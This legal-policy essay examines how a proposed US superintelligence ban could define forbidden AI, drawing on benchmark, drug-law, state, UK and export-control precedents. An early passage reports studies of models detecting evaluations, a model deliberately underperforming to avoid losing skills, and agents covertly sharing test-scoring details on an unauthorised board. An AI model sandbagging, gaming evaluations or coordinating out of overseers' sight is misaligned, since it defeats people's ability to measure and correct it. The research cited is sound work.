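Lawmakers could define a forbidden ability by a score on a particular test instead of a general description. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency but opposes the bill, partly because he finds it "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). He was responding to the September 3 version, but his objection applies as much to the version that followed.

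The software around a model can greatly change its score on a test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of real programming problems with an early set-up and 28.3% with a later one that organised its work better. A law forbidding models that solved a quarter of the problems would have banned GPT-4 only with the later set-up. Removing faulty and unfair problems from the set can also change a score. When reviewers did this, the score of GPT-4o, a newer model, rose from 16% to 33.2%.

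Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools or having it choose among several attempts. They estimated that most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. On the right task, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Although these gains are specific to particular tasks, the forbidden traits are also task-specific.

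Models may also behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

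A model's ability to recognise a test matters if the model has a reason to do badly. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and documents describing the consequences of the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they said a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The researchers designed the test to see whether models would underperform, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary testing. But a law under which an agency removes dangerous capabilities from any model that scores too high would create much the same situation, and models trained on public text could learn about it.

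The agents in the July 2026 incident that the sponsors cite were taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. When agents have studied how a test is scored, their results are doubtful evidence of what they can do elsewhere.

Whether developers have fair notice depends on how Congress defines the forbidden capability. If a statute forbids models that "can" hack but doesn't specify a test, a developer doesn't know whether its own reasonable effort to check is enough or whether it must anticipate the best technique anyone will ever find. The problem is more than difficulty of proof, because the statute hasn't defined the fact to be proved. If the statute specifies the test, its version, the tools and the time allowed, the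 developer has clear notice. But the model may still be dangerous in ways the test misses, and companies will be tempted to train their models to score just below the legal threshold.

### Defining a model by its resemblance to others

Drug law offers another approach. Chemists can alter an illegal drug slightly to produce a new one that no statute names, so in 1986 Congress extended the ban to "analogues". Roughly, an analogue has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a seriously restricted drug. It must also have a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. A parallel AI law would ban models whose abilities are substantially similar to those of a listed model.

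Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of illegal stimulants, to a video shop in Virginia. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was dealing in a controlled substance. They could show either that he knew the substance was illegal, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue of a controlled substance, even if he did not know that the law covered it. McFadden had argued that the statute would be vague unless the Court required more knowledge. The Court replied that the knowledge requirement it had described already reduced any vagueness.

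The comparison with drug law is encouraging for drafters, but AI models are harder to compare in advance than drugs. A chemist can draw a molecule and compare it with a listed drug before making it. An AI developer can describe a planned model's size and design, but these do not reveal its abilities the way a structure defines a molecule. What matters is whether the finished model does similar things to a prohibited one, and the developer may not be able to tell that before training. Even with drugs, knowing every feature of a substance does not help a defendant if experts cannot agree whether those features make it similar to a listed drug, as in the prosecution that the Congressional Research Service cites.

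Marcus's preferred alternative also relies on a comparison. He quotes Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, whose proposal would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems they reasonably expect to be "significantly below the current frontier" in programming, hacking and autonomy. Anyone who wanted to build something with more intelligence, generality and autonomy combined would first have to show an independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control it. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would impose a permanent ban that only Congress could lift.

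This has advantages as a licensing rule, since a developer in doubt could ask before training. But it would be a worse way to define a crime than a list of traits in one respect, because the frontier moves whenever a competitor improves its models, and some of the strongest models may be secret. A small company might be unable to find out where the frontier was, let alone whether its planned model would be significantly below it. Congress could fix this by having the authority publish a list of reference models and their scores.

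### AI that speeds up AI research

The first precursor trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, would have the most immediate effect. The worry is that recursive self-improvement could make progress too fast for people to supervise. According to Reason, the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so the bill's coverage of it depends mostly on this trait.

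Applying the words "greatly accelerate" requires a measurement, and a good one now exists. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

If the rate of progress was 1 earlier and is 2 now, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the rate without AI would be below 1.5. AI has therefore raised the rate by more than a third. If AI accounts for all of the increase, AI has doubled the rate. An ordinary person might call a doubling "great" but hesitate to use the word for an increase of a third. The bill sets no figure, so the two sides at a trial could accept METR's estimate in full and still disagree about whether the acceleration was "great".

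The estimate also describes Anthropic as a whole, with its many models, large research staff and ample computing power, but the bill forbids individual systems. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular system could produce the acceleration, and a defendant could reply that the acceleration came from several models working with people. The same model might greatly speed up research at a company with plenty of chips but hardly at all at a university with few.

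Reason points out that "automate" needs no adverb, so a model that automates research is covered however little time it saves. But the bill does not specify how much of the research a model has to automate. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. These agents qualify if "automate the process" means doing some of the steps, but not if it means doing the whole job.

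The second reading would also cover ordinary software. Ganglani's example is automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the ones that work best. Researchers have used these programs for years, and nobody regards them as a danger to humanity. A court would probably look for a reading that excluded them, but there is no obvious place in the text to draw the line between a settings search and an automated laboratory.

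The bill's sponsors seem to favour a broad reading. According to Reason, they said when introducing it that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If so, the ban would apply to existing models at the leading companies, and Reason concludes that it would outlaw them. Ganglani's claim that no current model is superintelligent does not contradict this, because one precursor trait is enough for the ban to apply. The sponsors' statement may also make a vagueness challenge harder for those companies. Under *Humanitarian Law Project*, a company whose agents already do much of its research could have trouble arguing that it had no notice.

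Casar has suggested that his "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to the existing act. A short bill that copied only the first of the act's six traits would remove some of the act's worst wording, including the reference to the capacity to deceive humans, but it would keep the uncertainty about "automate" and "greatly".

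A skinny bill could instead criminalize a practice, such as letting an AI system start a training run above a stated size, or change the code for one, unless a named employee has approved that run or change. The company would know at the time whether it was complying, and investigators could check its logs. Lawyers would still argue about whether clicking a button 400 times a day counts as approval, and Congress might have to require a minimum review. The rule would also miss a company whose staff conscientiously approved every step of a research programme they no longer understood.

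## Can the purpose of training draw the line?

Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, but they know what they are trying to make. A purpose definition makes a training run lawful or criminal depending on that aim. Suppose two laboratories fine-tune the same biology model on the same published influenza data, using the same amount of computing. The first wants to predict which strains will evade next year's vaccine, and the second wants to design such a strain and release it. A purpose definition would forbid only the second run. A compute threshold would treat the two runs alike, and a capability threshold probably would too, since a model that can recognise an evasive strain can presumably help someone design one.

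Criminal law often uses a person's purpose to decide whether an act is a crime. In many American states, anyone may carry a crowbar, but carrying one with the intent to break into a house is a crime.

### What intent can and cannot cure

The second laboratory could hardly complain that the law took it by surprise, because its staff knew before the training run started, without testing anything, that they were trying to do exactly what the law forbids. The first laboratory would not break the law, at least in principle, if its model turned out to be good at designing viruses, because nobody there intended that.

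The Supreme Court relied on an intent requirement to uphold an unclear statute in *Screws v. United States* (1945). A Georgia sheriff and two other officers had beaten Robert Hall, a handcuffed Black man, to death. Prosecutors charged them under a federal statute that punished officials who wilfully deprived people of their constitutional rights. The officers argued that nobody could know everything the Constitution protects. The leading opinion interpreted "wilfully" to require an intent to violate a right that the Constitution's text or earlier decisions had already made specific. But it said that "willful conduct cannot make definite that which is undefined".

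An intent requirement therefore cannot make a word like "harmful" clear, just as a knowledge requirement could not make "dangerous" clear. A company building a model to write political attack advertisements intends to hurt a candidate's chances, but it cannot learn from its own motives whether the law counts that as "harm".

Drafters also have to choose between purpose and knowledge. A developer acts with the purpose of producing an ability if it wants the model to have it. It acts knowingly if it is practically certain that the model will have the ability, whether or not it wants that. A company that trains a model to find software faults so that customers can repair them may know that the model will also help hackers. If so, it could be guilty under a knowledge rule but not under a purpose rule.

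### Pipes, rolling papers and razor blades

American courts have dealt with many of these questions in cases about drug paraphernalia, the equipment people use to take or prepare illegal drugs. Much of it looks like ordinary merchandise, so the law has to distinguish goods by their purpose.

The ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* covered goods "designed or marketed for use" with drugs, and the Supreme Court interpreted the two verbs separately. "Designed" referred to the features the manufacturer had given an object, so it did not cover an ordinary tobacco pipe. "Marketed" referred to the shop's own conduct, and the justices thought a shop could hardly market something for a use without intending that use. The shop, Flipside, had displayed pipes and coloured rolling papers near the magazine *High Times* and a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine*, which made its intention fairly plain.

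A later federal statute covered items "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994) reached the U.S. Supreme Court after officers seized pipes, bongs, scales, substances for diluting drugs, and advertisements for a shop's drug-related products, according to the Court's summary. The shop and its owner argued that "primarily intended" referred to what the seller personally had in mind. The Court read the phrase objectively, as referring to the items' likely use. Prosecutors still had to prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not that the seller wanted them to.

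On that reading, a seller's sincere belief that the goods are legal does little to protect him. The owner of The Headquarters, a West Virginia shop, wanted to present evidence that distributors and similar businesses had advised him that his merchandise was legal. The trial judge excluded it as irrelevant. The owner pleaded guilty and appealed, and the appeals court upheld the ruling in an opinion reproduced by Justia.

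*Tainted by drugs*, a short article by the journalist Jacob Sullum about a raid on the comedian Tommy Chong's glass-pipe company, criticises the objective test. Sullum argues that what matters in practice is the judgment of a prosecutor who doesn't believe a "For Tobacco Use Only" sign. His worry about arbitrary enforcement is reasonable, but if the sign settled the matter, every shop would put one up, and AI developers could just as easily write "for research use only" in a model's licence.

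The Court noted in *Posters 'N' Things* that items with many uses, such as scales, razor blades and mirrors, might raise more serious vagueness concerns, and left that question for another case. A general-purpose AI model also has many uses, which makes it much more like these items than like a bong, which is made mainly for drug use.

### Texas: "intent" and "sole intent"

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has been in force since January 1, 2026. An earlier proposal would have imposed sweeping requirements similar to the EU's, according to *Texas Enacts Responsible AI Governance Act*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. The enacted version instead bans a few practices and makes liability depend mostly on intent.

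The clauses on private companies usually forbid them to "develop or deploy" an AI system for certain purposes, and developing a system presumably includes training it. The required state of mind varies by clause. A company may not develop a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Other clauses apply only if the company's "sole intent" is either to impair someone's constitutional rights or to produce child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

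The penalties are civil and run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation, and cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. A company that has only trained a model therefore pays nothing, although the attorney general could perhaps still ask a court to order it to stop, since the exemption mentions only civil penalties.

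The discrimination clause is probably the clearest, because it refers to existing civil rights law, which courts have interpreted for decades. It also provides that a system's unequal effects on different groups do not by themselves prove intent. The clause on constitutional rights is harder to apply. The Constitution mostly restricts governments, so it is unclear what a private company would have to intend in order to infringe someone's constitutional rights with a chatbot. The defendants in *Screws*, by contrast, were police officers, and the right they had violated, not to be punished without a trial, was well established.

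The word "sole" causes a different problem. A developer who trains an image model to make both illegal deepfakes and legal pornography has two intents, so the clause doesn't apply. The developer might even argue that the only real intent was to make money, though a court could answer that the clause concerns the system's purpose, whatever the developer's motive. The legislature left "sole" out of a neighbouring ban on chatbots that imitate a child in sexual text conversations. The act therefore makes it easier to penalise the developer of a system that writes such text than the developer of one that makes abuse images.

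### Tennessee: a felony that became a study

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) came much closer to a criminal ban on training. As introduced, it made it an offence to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide or homicide, providing emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. A violation was a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years. People harmed by a violation could also sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages.

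The bill did not make the required state of mind clear. To "train" something "to" act in a certain way suggests an aim, as when someone trains a dog to bite, but "knowingly" suggests that awareness of the likely result is enough. The *Research Plan* (2026) of the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, paraphrases the offence even more broadly, as knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause" one of the harms. On that reading, almost every chatbot developer would be at risk because, as TACIR also notes, developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a prompt. TACIR was not giving a legal opinion, but if a neutral agency could read the bill this way, a prosecutor could too.

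Some of the eight items were vague and others were merely broad. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) calls "emotional support" and acting as a "companion" inherently subjective, and says that simulating a human describes the basic design of conversational chatbots. The second complaint is about breadth, because a developer could tell that the bill covered its chatbot. The vaguest item was training a system to interact so that a person "would feel" able to form a friendship with it. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on groups who annoyed passers-by on the pavement, since different people find different things annoying. People also differ in how readily they make friends, so a developer may intend its chatbot to be friendly and still not know whether it has intended a crime.

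The bill's definitions raised further doubts. "Train" included developing a large language model if the developer knew that someone would use it to teach another AI, but it is unclear whether the developer also had to know the second AI's purpose. The bill excluded customer-service bots from its definition of a "chatbot", but the offence applied to all "artificial intelligence", so the exclusion arguably had no effect.

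None of this became law. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026), both chambers approved a new text on April 23, 2026, that only requires TACIR to study AI and report by January 31, 2027, and the governor signed it on May 22. Readers can easily miss the change because another bill tracker's page, LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), marks the bill as enacted and opens its summary with the felony. The legislature did pass a separate bill that prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. That law regulates how a chatbot presents itself, which an outsider can check by using it.

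### Britain: tools made for a crime

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence would cover someone who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose. The offence also covers possessing or supplying such a tool, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parliament passed the act in April 2026, but the official statute website lists this offence as not yet in force.

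The offence relies on established definitions of illegal images, from statutes of 1978 and 2009 that courts and police already use. The mental element is less explicit. Someone charged with possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone charged with making the tool has no such defence, and the wording of the offence includes no term like "intends". Presumably the phrase "for use" supplies the mental element, since it is hard to make something for a particular use by accident.

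The act also doesn't specify whether the forbidden use has to be the only one. The offence was based on an amendment by Baroness Kidron. She told the House of Lords on March 2, 2026, that the offence dealt only with files "deliberately and exclusively" created for abuse images, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. A note to an amendment in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers uses the phrase "specifically designed". The offence itself contains neither "exclusively" nor "specifically". Someone who adapted a model to make both legal pornography and abuse images could argue that Parliament meant the offence to exclude models with mixed uses. The argument looks weak, because creating abuse images would still be one of the model's purposes. English courts sometimes consult debates to interpret an ambiguous statute, but they normally rely on statements by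 the minister or other promoter of the bill, and Kidron was neither.

Kidron also proposed an amendment requiring online services to assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. This requirement could have covered general-purpose models. The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121. The minister, Lord Hanson, said it would duplicate existing regulation and could create legal uncertainty. He also pointed to a separate clause that protects people whom the government authorises to test models for these harms. Without some such protection, a company testing whether its model can produce illegal images might commit a crime if the model produces one.

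The same act applies an objective test, similar to the one in *Posters 'N' Things*, to "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of people. The test is whether a "reasonable person", considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied for this use. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool on someone without that person's consent. The offence came into force on June 29, 2026, and carries a maximum sentence of three years. In October, the Home Office issued guidance to police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

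A photo editor with weak filters is a hard case under this test. If its maker advertises it for holiday pictures, a reasonable person would probably not think it was made for nudification. If the maker also buys advertisements on sites that share fake nudes, the answer may change even though the software is the same. The maker has some warning because it controls its own advertising, but it has less warning about how many filters amount to "all reasonable steps".

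### Proving what a run was for

The Texas act offers a useful list of evidence. After a complaint from the public, the attorney general can demand that a company describe its system's purpose and intended use, type of training data, evaluation metrics, known limitations and safeguards. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) expects many private companies to face regulatory review as a result, although the act prohibits only a few intentional harms.

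Training data is the most useful evidence of a developer's purpose when someone had to choose it. A developer who pays specialists to write 5,000 step-by-step protocols for making viruses more contagious will have to explain why. A few such protocols among trillions of words of web text show very little, and a developer who spent money removing them has good evidence that it did not want the model to learn from them.

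In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the model's attempts is close to a written statement of what the developer wants. In the influenza example, the first laboratory might reward the model for correctly predicting whether known strains evade a vaccine, while the second would reward it for designing new ones that do. But a jury can still infer the wrong purpose from the scoring program. A vaccine company might also want the model to design evasive strains, so that it could run computer tests of its vaccine against them before they appeared in nature. Similarly, safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive people to test methods of catching deception.

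The scoring program in these cases proves which ability the developer wanted, but not how anyone intended to use it. A statute therefore has to specify whether "purpose" refers to the ability or to its intended use. If it forbids training a model in order to make it able to design evasive viruses, the vaccine company is guilty unless there is an exception. If it forbids training a model in order to enable someone to cause an epidemic, the company is innocent, but prosecutors would have to prove much more.

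The best evidence of a model's eventual use is often in internal documents, such as emails, budgets, sales presentations and the targets that managers set for the model. Large companies produce many of these, and the people who write them do not all agree. A joke about building a cyberweapon between two engineers on a team of 300 is poor evidence of the company's purpose, but a product plan approved by the chief executive is good evidence. The British act makes company officers personally liable if an offence happens with their "consent or connivance", but prosecutors still have to show that the company committed it.

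The purpose of a training run can also change partway through. Engineers training a model to repair software might notice that it is good at breaking into networks, and then add exercises to improve that skill. A statute that applied only to their purpose at the start would not cover this. A safer statute would forbid starting or continuing a run for the prohibited purpose, so that the engineers would know they were breaking the law when they added the exercises.

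These are mostly difficulties of proof, which don't make a law vague under *Williams*. Juries in fraud trials routinely infer intent from emails and conduct. But a purpose rule gives honest developers less security than it first appears to, because an investigator may misread an innocent company's records as evidence of a prohibited purpose. The rule may also encourage companies to write less down.

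### Models with many purposes

A company that trains a frontier model wants it to be good at almost everything customers might pay for. Its engineers could truthfully say the model is for tutoring, programming, drug discovery and several hundred other uses. The model may also be able to help with biological weapons, even if none of the engineers have any interest in them.

The word "primarily" works badly for a general-purpose model. If 50 million people use the model and 500 of them want help with a weapon, that is one user in 100,000. No jury could reasonably find that weapons were the model's primary use, although a single success among the 500 might kill thousands of people. "Sole" is weaker still, since a developer can escape it by adding any genuine second use. If the drafters drop both words and forbid training for "any" dangerous purpose, they may catch companies that deliberately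 teach a model virology to help vaccine researchers. Naming the forbidden purpose narrowly would avoid this, but the clause would still not cover a general-purpose model whose developer had no such purpose.

A purpose definition also doesn't cover dangerous abilities that arise unintentionally, like the programming model's skill at hacking. That is fair to the developer, but the model would be just as dangerous as one built for hacking.

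Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill would likely reject a purpose-based ban because it would leave most of the largest training runs legal. The companies they worry about say they want to cure diseases and make people richer, and many of their employees surely mean it. A purpose-based ban could work well against someone who adapts a small model to commit a crime, which is the main target of the British offence.

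## What do export controls show about defining dangerous technology?

For decades, American export law has combined numerical limits, descriptions of what a product is designed to do, and rules about how the buyer will use it. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders and Casar bill. Appeals courts have rejected the main vagueness challenges to export law. Supporters of a training ban could fairly cite that record, but the courts relied heavily on features of export law that a ban on training inside the United States might not have.

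### Lists, catch-alls, licences and rulings

The Commerce Department controls exports of products and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls exports of weapons and other "defense articles". Each publishes a list of what it controls, and Commerce's list usually gives technical parameters. In 1988, for example, it covered hot isostatic presses, machines that apply equal pressure to a material from every side, if the chamber was at least 5 inches across. An exporter could check whether a press met that threshold by measuring its chamber.

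A list of parameters misses parts and accessories, which come in too many varieties to describe individually, so both departments also control items designed for use with something on the list. Under their catch-all rules, an unlisted product needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a prohibited end user or a prohibited end use, such as making chemical weapons. Commerce's regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, such as a seller declining to ask what a suspicious customer wants the goods for.

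Most export controls require a licence rather than ban the export, so the government can change what it allows without redefining the controlled technology. The US Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denying licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China with case-by-case review. Sellers still needed a licence but had a better chance of getting one.

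Exporters classify their own goods and can ask for an official ruling when they are unsure. The Commerce Department gives advisory opinions, and the State Department decides whether an item belongs on its Munitions List. The State Department does not officially publish its decisions, which caused trouble in two of the leading cases.

### A control panel with spare capacity

The Commerce Department's 1988 export control list used the phrase "specially designed" more than 100 times without defining it. The case of Fiber Materials depended on what the phrase meant. In 1985 the company agreed to sell the Indian government an 18-inch isostatic press and a control panel. Such presses can make carbon material suitable for ballistic missiles. As Judge Dyk recounted in *United States v. Lachman* (2004), the parties changed the contract in 1987 to specify a 4.9-inch press, just under the export control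 limit. On the same day, the company's president signed a letter promising that the panel would have "added capacity" for a larger one. The company shipped the small press and the panel in 1988 without a licence. Three years later, its engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

The small press needed no licence, but the list also covered controls "specially designed" for larger presses. The defendants said this meant only a control panel designed exclusively for the larger size, while the prosecution said it included one designed to run both sizes. A jury convicted the defendants, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, ruling that the phrase was too vague. The defendants had found minutes of a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their Cold War export controls, in which American delegates gave the phrase the narrow meaning.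 One former Commerce official swore that he had told exporters the same thing at industry seminars.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, reinstated the convictions. Dictionaries supported both readings, so the court chose the one that fit the statute's purpose of protecting national security. If the phrase covered only parts with a single use, an exporter could avoid the controls by adding a harmless second use. The court held that a device is specially designed for a controlled item if its maker intentionally created it for use with that item and it can be used that way.

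That reading closes the kind of loophole that the words "sole intent" create in the Texas act. If a court applied *Lachman* to a statute forbidding models "specially designed" to attack computer networks, the ban would cover a model whose developer intended it to attack networks and succeeded, even if the model could also write tax software.

The court relied on *Hoffman Estates* in deciding whether the company had fair notice. It reasoned that export rules regulate sophisticated companies that necessarily consult lawyers, and that Fiber Materials could have asked Commerce for an opinion. It treated the officials' private understanding as irrelevant because exporters had no access to it. It also disregarded informal remarks at seminars, since someone planning a crime could attend one and ask a question designed to get a helpful answer. But Dyk recognised that a company might lack fair notice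 when an agency has publicly contradicted itself, or when a regulation is so unclear that only the agency could explain it and the agency has not done so.

The decision was generous to the government. If the American delegation to COCOM and at least one Commerce official read the phrase as the defendants did, reasonable people could evidently differ about its meaning, which was the Supreme Court's test in *Connally*. After the convictions, government statements called the phrase "confusing" and "ambiguous". The trial judge's instructions to the jury make the result easier to accept. To convict, the jury had to find that each defendant knew the panel needed a licence, and a defendant who had made an honest mistake, even a negligent one, was not guilty. Even a badly written law is unlikely to trap innocent people under that instruction.

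### Secret rulings and guilty minds

In 2007 Doli Pulungan, who was not an industry insider, tried to buy 100 Leupold riflescopes and send them to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and a State Department official testified that this model qualified. The official would not say what the specifications were or why the scope met them, and the prosecution did not produce the department's ruling. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that the scope was covered, and Pulungan received a four-year sentence.

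In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed. Chief Judge Easterbrook compared the government's position to secret law. He reasoned that people can adjust their conduct to a published regulation, but not to a decision that an unnamed official keeps in a desk drawer until the trial. The manufacturer had requested and received a ruling in 2003, but the buyer had no way of knowing about it.

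The court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that Pulungan acted wilfully, which the government conceded meant knowing that the scopes required a licence. It did not hold the regulation void for vagueness. Pulungan had lied about the destination and believed he was evading an American embargo on Indonesia, but the embargo had ended two years earlier. Easterbrook thought officials could avoid such cases by listing in the regulation every scope they had tested and found to qualify, while stating that the list was not complete.

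In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit required less knowledge for a conviction. John Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of small drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to technical data from the project and took some of it on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the data was restricted. A jury convicted him, and he too received a four-year sentence. His appeal was largely about wilfulness, and the court held that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

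Under the version of wilfulness the government conceded in *Pulungan*, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI engineer knew the statute covered the model, but under *Roth* it could be enough that the company's lawyer had told the engineer the training run was illegal. Roth's case also shows that export controls can apply to laboratory work inside the United States, since giving a foreign student controlled data counts as an export.

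Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei, whose company bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China, brought the fullest challenge to the Munitions List. Two of their shipments contained phase shifters, components that adjust the timing of a wave. The list covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military electronics, except those in normal commercial use. The State Department did not rule that the list covered the phase shifters until after Wu and Wei had exported them. They argued that nobody could have known at the time of export that the parts were covered.

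Chief Judge Lynch's opinion for the First Circuit in *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013) rejected the vagueness claim. She thought it sensible to list attributes rather than product names, because manufacturers change names too often for officials to keep a list of them up to date. The court asked only whether "these particular defendants" had fair notice, and found ample evidence that they believed the phase shifters needed licences (quoted on the legal blog Federal Tax Crimes, 2013). By 2005 suppliers were telling the American office "every day" that its orders needed licences, and Wu had told staff to avoid saying where the parts were going. When a manager raised the issue, Wu replied that he was not afraid to go to jail. Judge Motz had also focused on the particular defendants in her opinion for the Fourth Circuit in *United States v. Hsu* (2004).

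Federal Tax Crimes accepts that the reasoning is internally consistent but doubts that it fits how courts treat similar ideas elsewhere. That doubt seems justified, because Pulungan also believed he was breaking the law and was wrong about what the law was. Such a belief is good evidence against a claim of unfair surprise, but it doesn't show whether a regulation covers a particular component.

The appeals court still threw out the convictions on the two phase shifter counts, because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the phase shifters met the list's description. It upheld Wu's other 15 convictions. He was later re-sentenced to 84 months in prison, down from 97.

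### Defining "specially designed" in steps

Commerce finally published a general definition of "specially designed" in 2013, as part of a wider reform of export controls, and the State Department adopted a very similar one. The definition first catches items broadly and then releases some of them:

1. An item is caught if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function the list describes.
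2. A part, accessory or piece of software is also caught if it is for use in or with a listed item.
3. The exporter then checks whether a part, accessory or piece of software caught in either way qualifies for release. It does if officials have already ruled that it is not controlled in this way, if it is something as simple as a screw or washer, or if it is equivalent to a part already in production for uncontrolled products.
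4. It also qualifies if the developer made it for both controlled and uncontrolled products, as a general-purpose item, or only for products under little or no control. The exporter must be able to prove this with documents from the time of development.

An exporter can apply these tests in order, and two exporters with the same records should usually get the same answer. Applying the phrase "peculiarly responsible" still takes engineering judgment, but the later tests often make that judgment unnecessary for parts.

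The defendants in *Lachman* might have done better under this definition. Their panel was for use with a controlled press, so the second step would probably catch it. But they had also designed it for an uncontrolled press, and their contract and drawings might have been enough to release it. If so, to give exporters a rule they could apply, Commerce accepted some of the evasion that the First Circuit had feared.

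An AI statute could borrow the sequence, but not all of the releases. Releasing general-purpose items makes sense for a bolt or a power supply, since they add little to the weapon that contains them. The most capable AI models are general-purpose by design, so the same release would exempt the models that supporters of a ban worry about most. Requiring documents from the time of development would be more useful. Developers have a reason to write less down when the law defines a prohibited model by its purpose, but under this rule a developer without records loses the exemption.

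### The AI rules

The most direct precedent for defining an AI model in export law never took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs these controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. This would have been easier to follow than a ban on training at the same threshold, because the developer would already have finished the model and could total the computing from its records. A developer that wrongly concluded its model was below the threshold would have exported it without a required licence, but training the model would still have been legal.

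Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. The regulation formally remained in place for another 18 months, and lawyers had to work out which parts still mattered. In May 2026 the bureau told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the guidance did not define the term. The vagueness doctrine hardly applies to a promise not to enforce a rule, because such a promise is not a criminal prohibition, but operators still could not tell from the guidance whether they were bona fide.

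On the day it abandoned the 2025 rule, the bureau also issued guidance about training. It warned that sellers of advanced chips might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for customers based in China or certain other countries, and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This definition is based on purpose, so a chip seller has to know what its customer's customer wants a model for. That may be hard to find out, especially if the model is general-purpose. The broad definition of "knowledge" gives sellers a reason to investigate, but it doesn't specify how military a model's intended use must be when a language model will serve both military and civilian customers.

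The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, measures computing power instead. It deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres because they cannot import them. A seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are "destined for use in data centers, wherever located", and will give a covered company access to a significant volume of computing power (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre starts serving these companies later, its owner or operator may need the licence.

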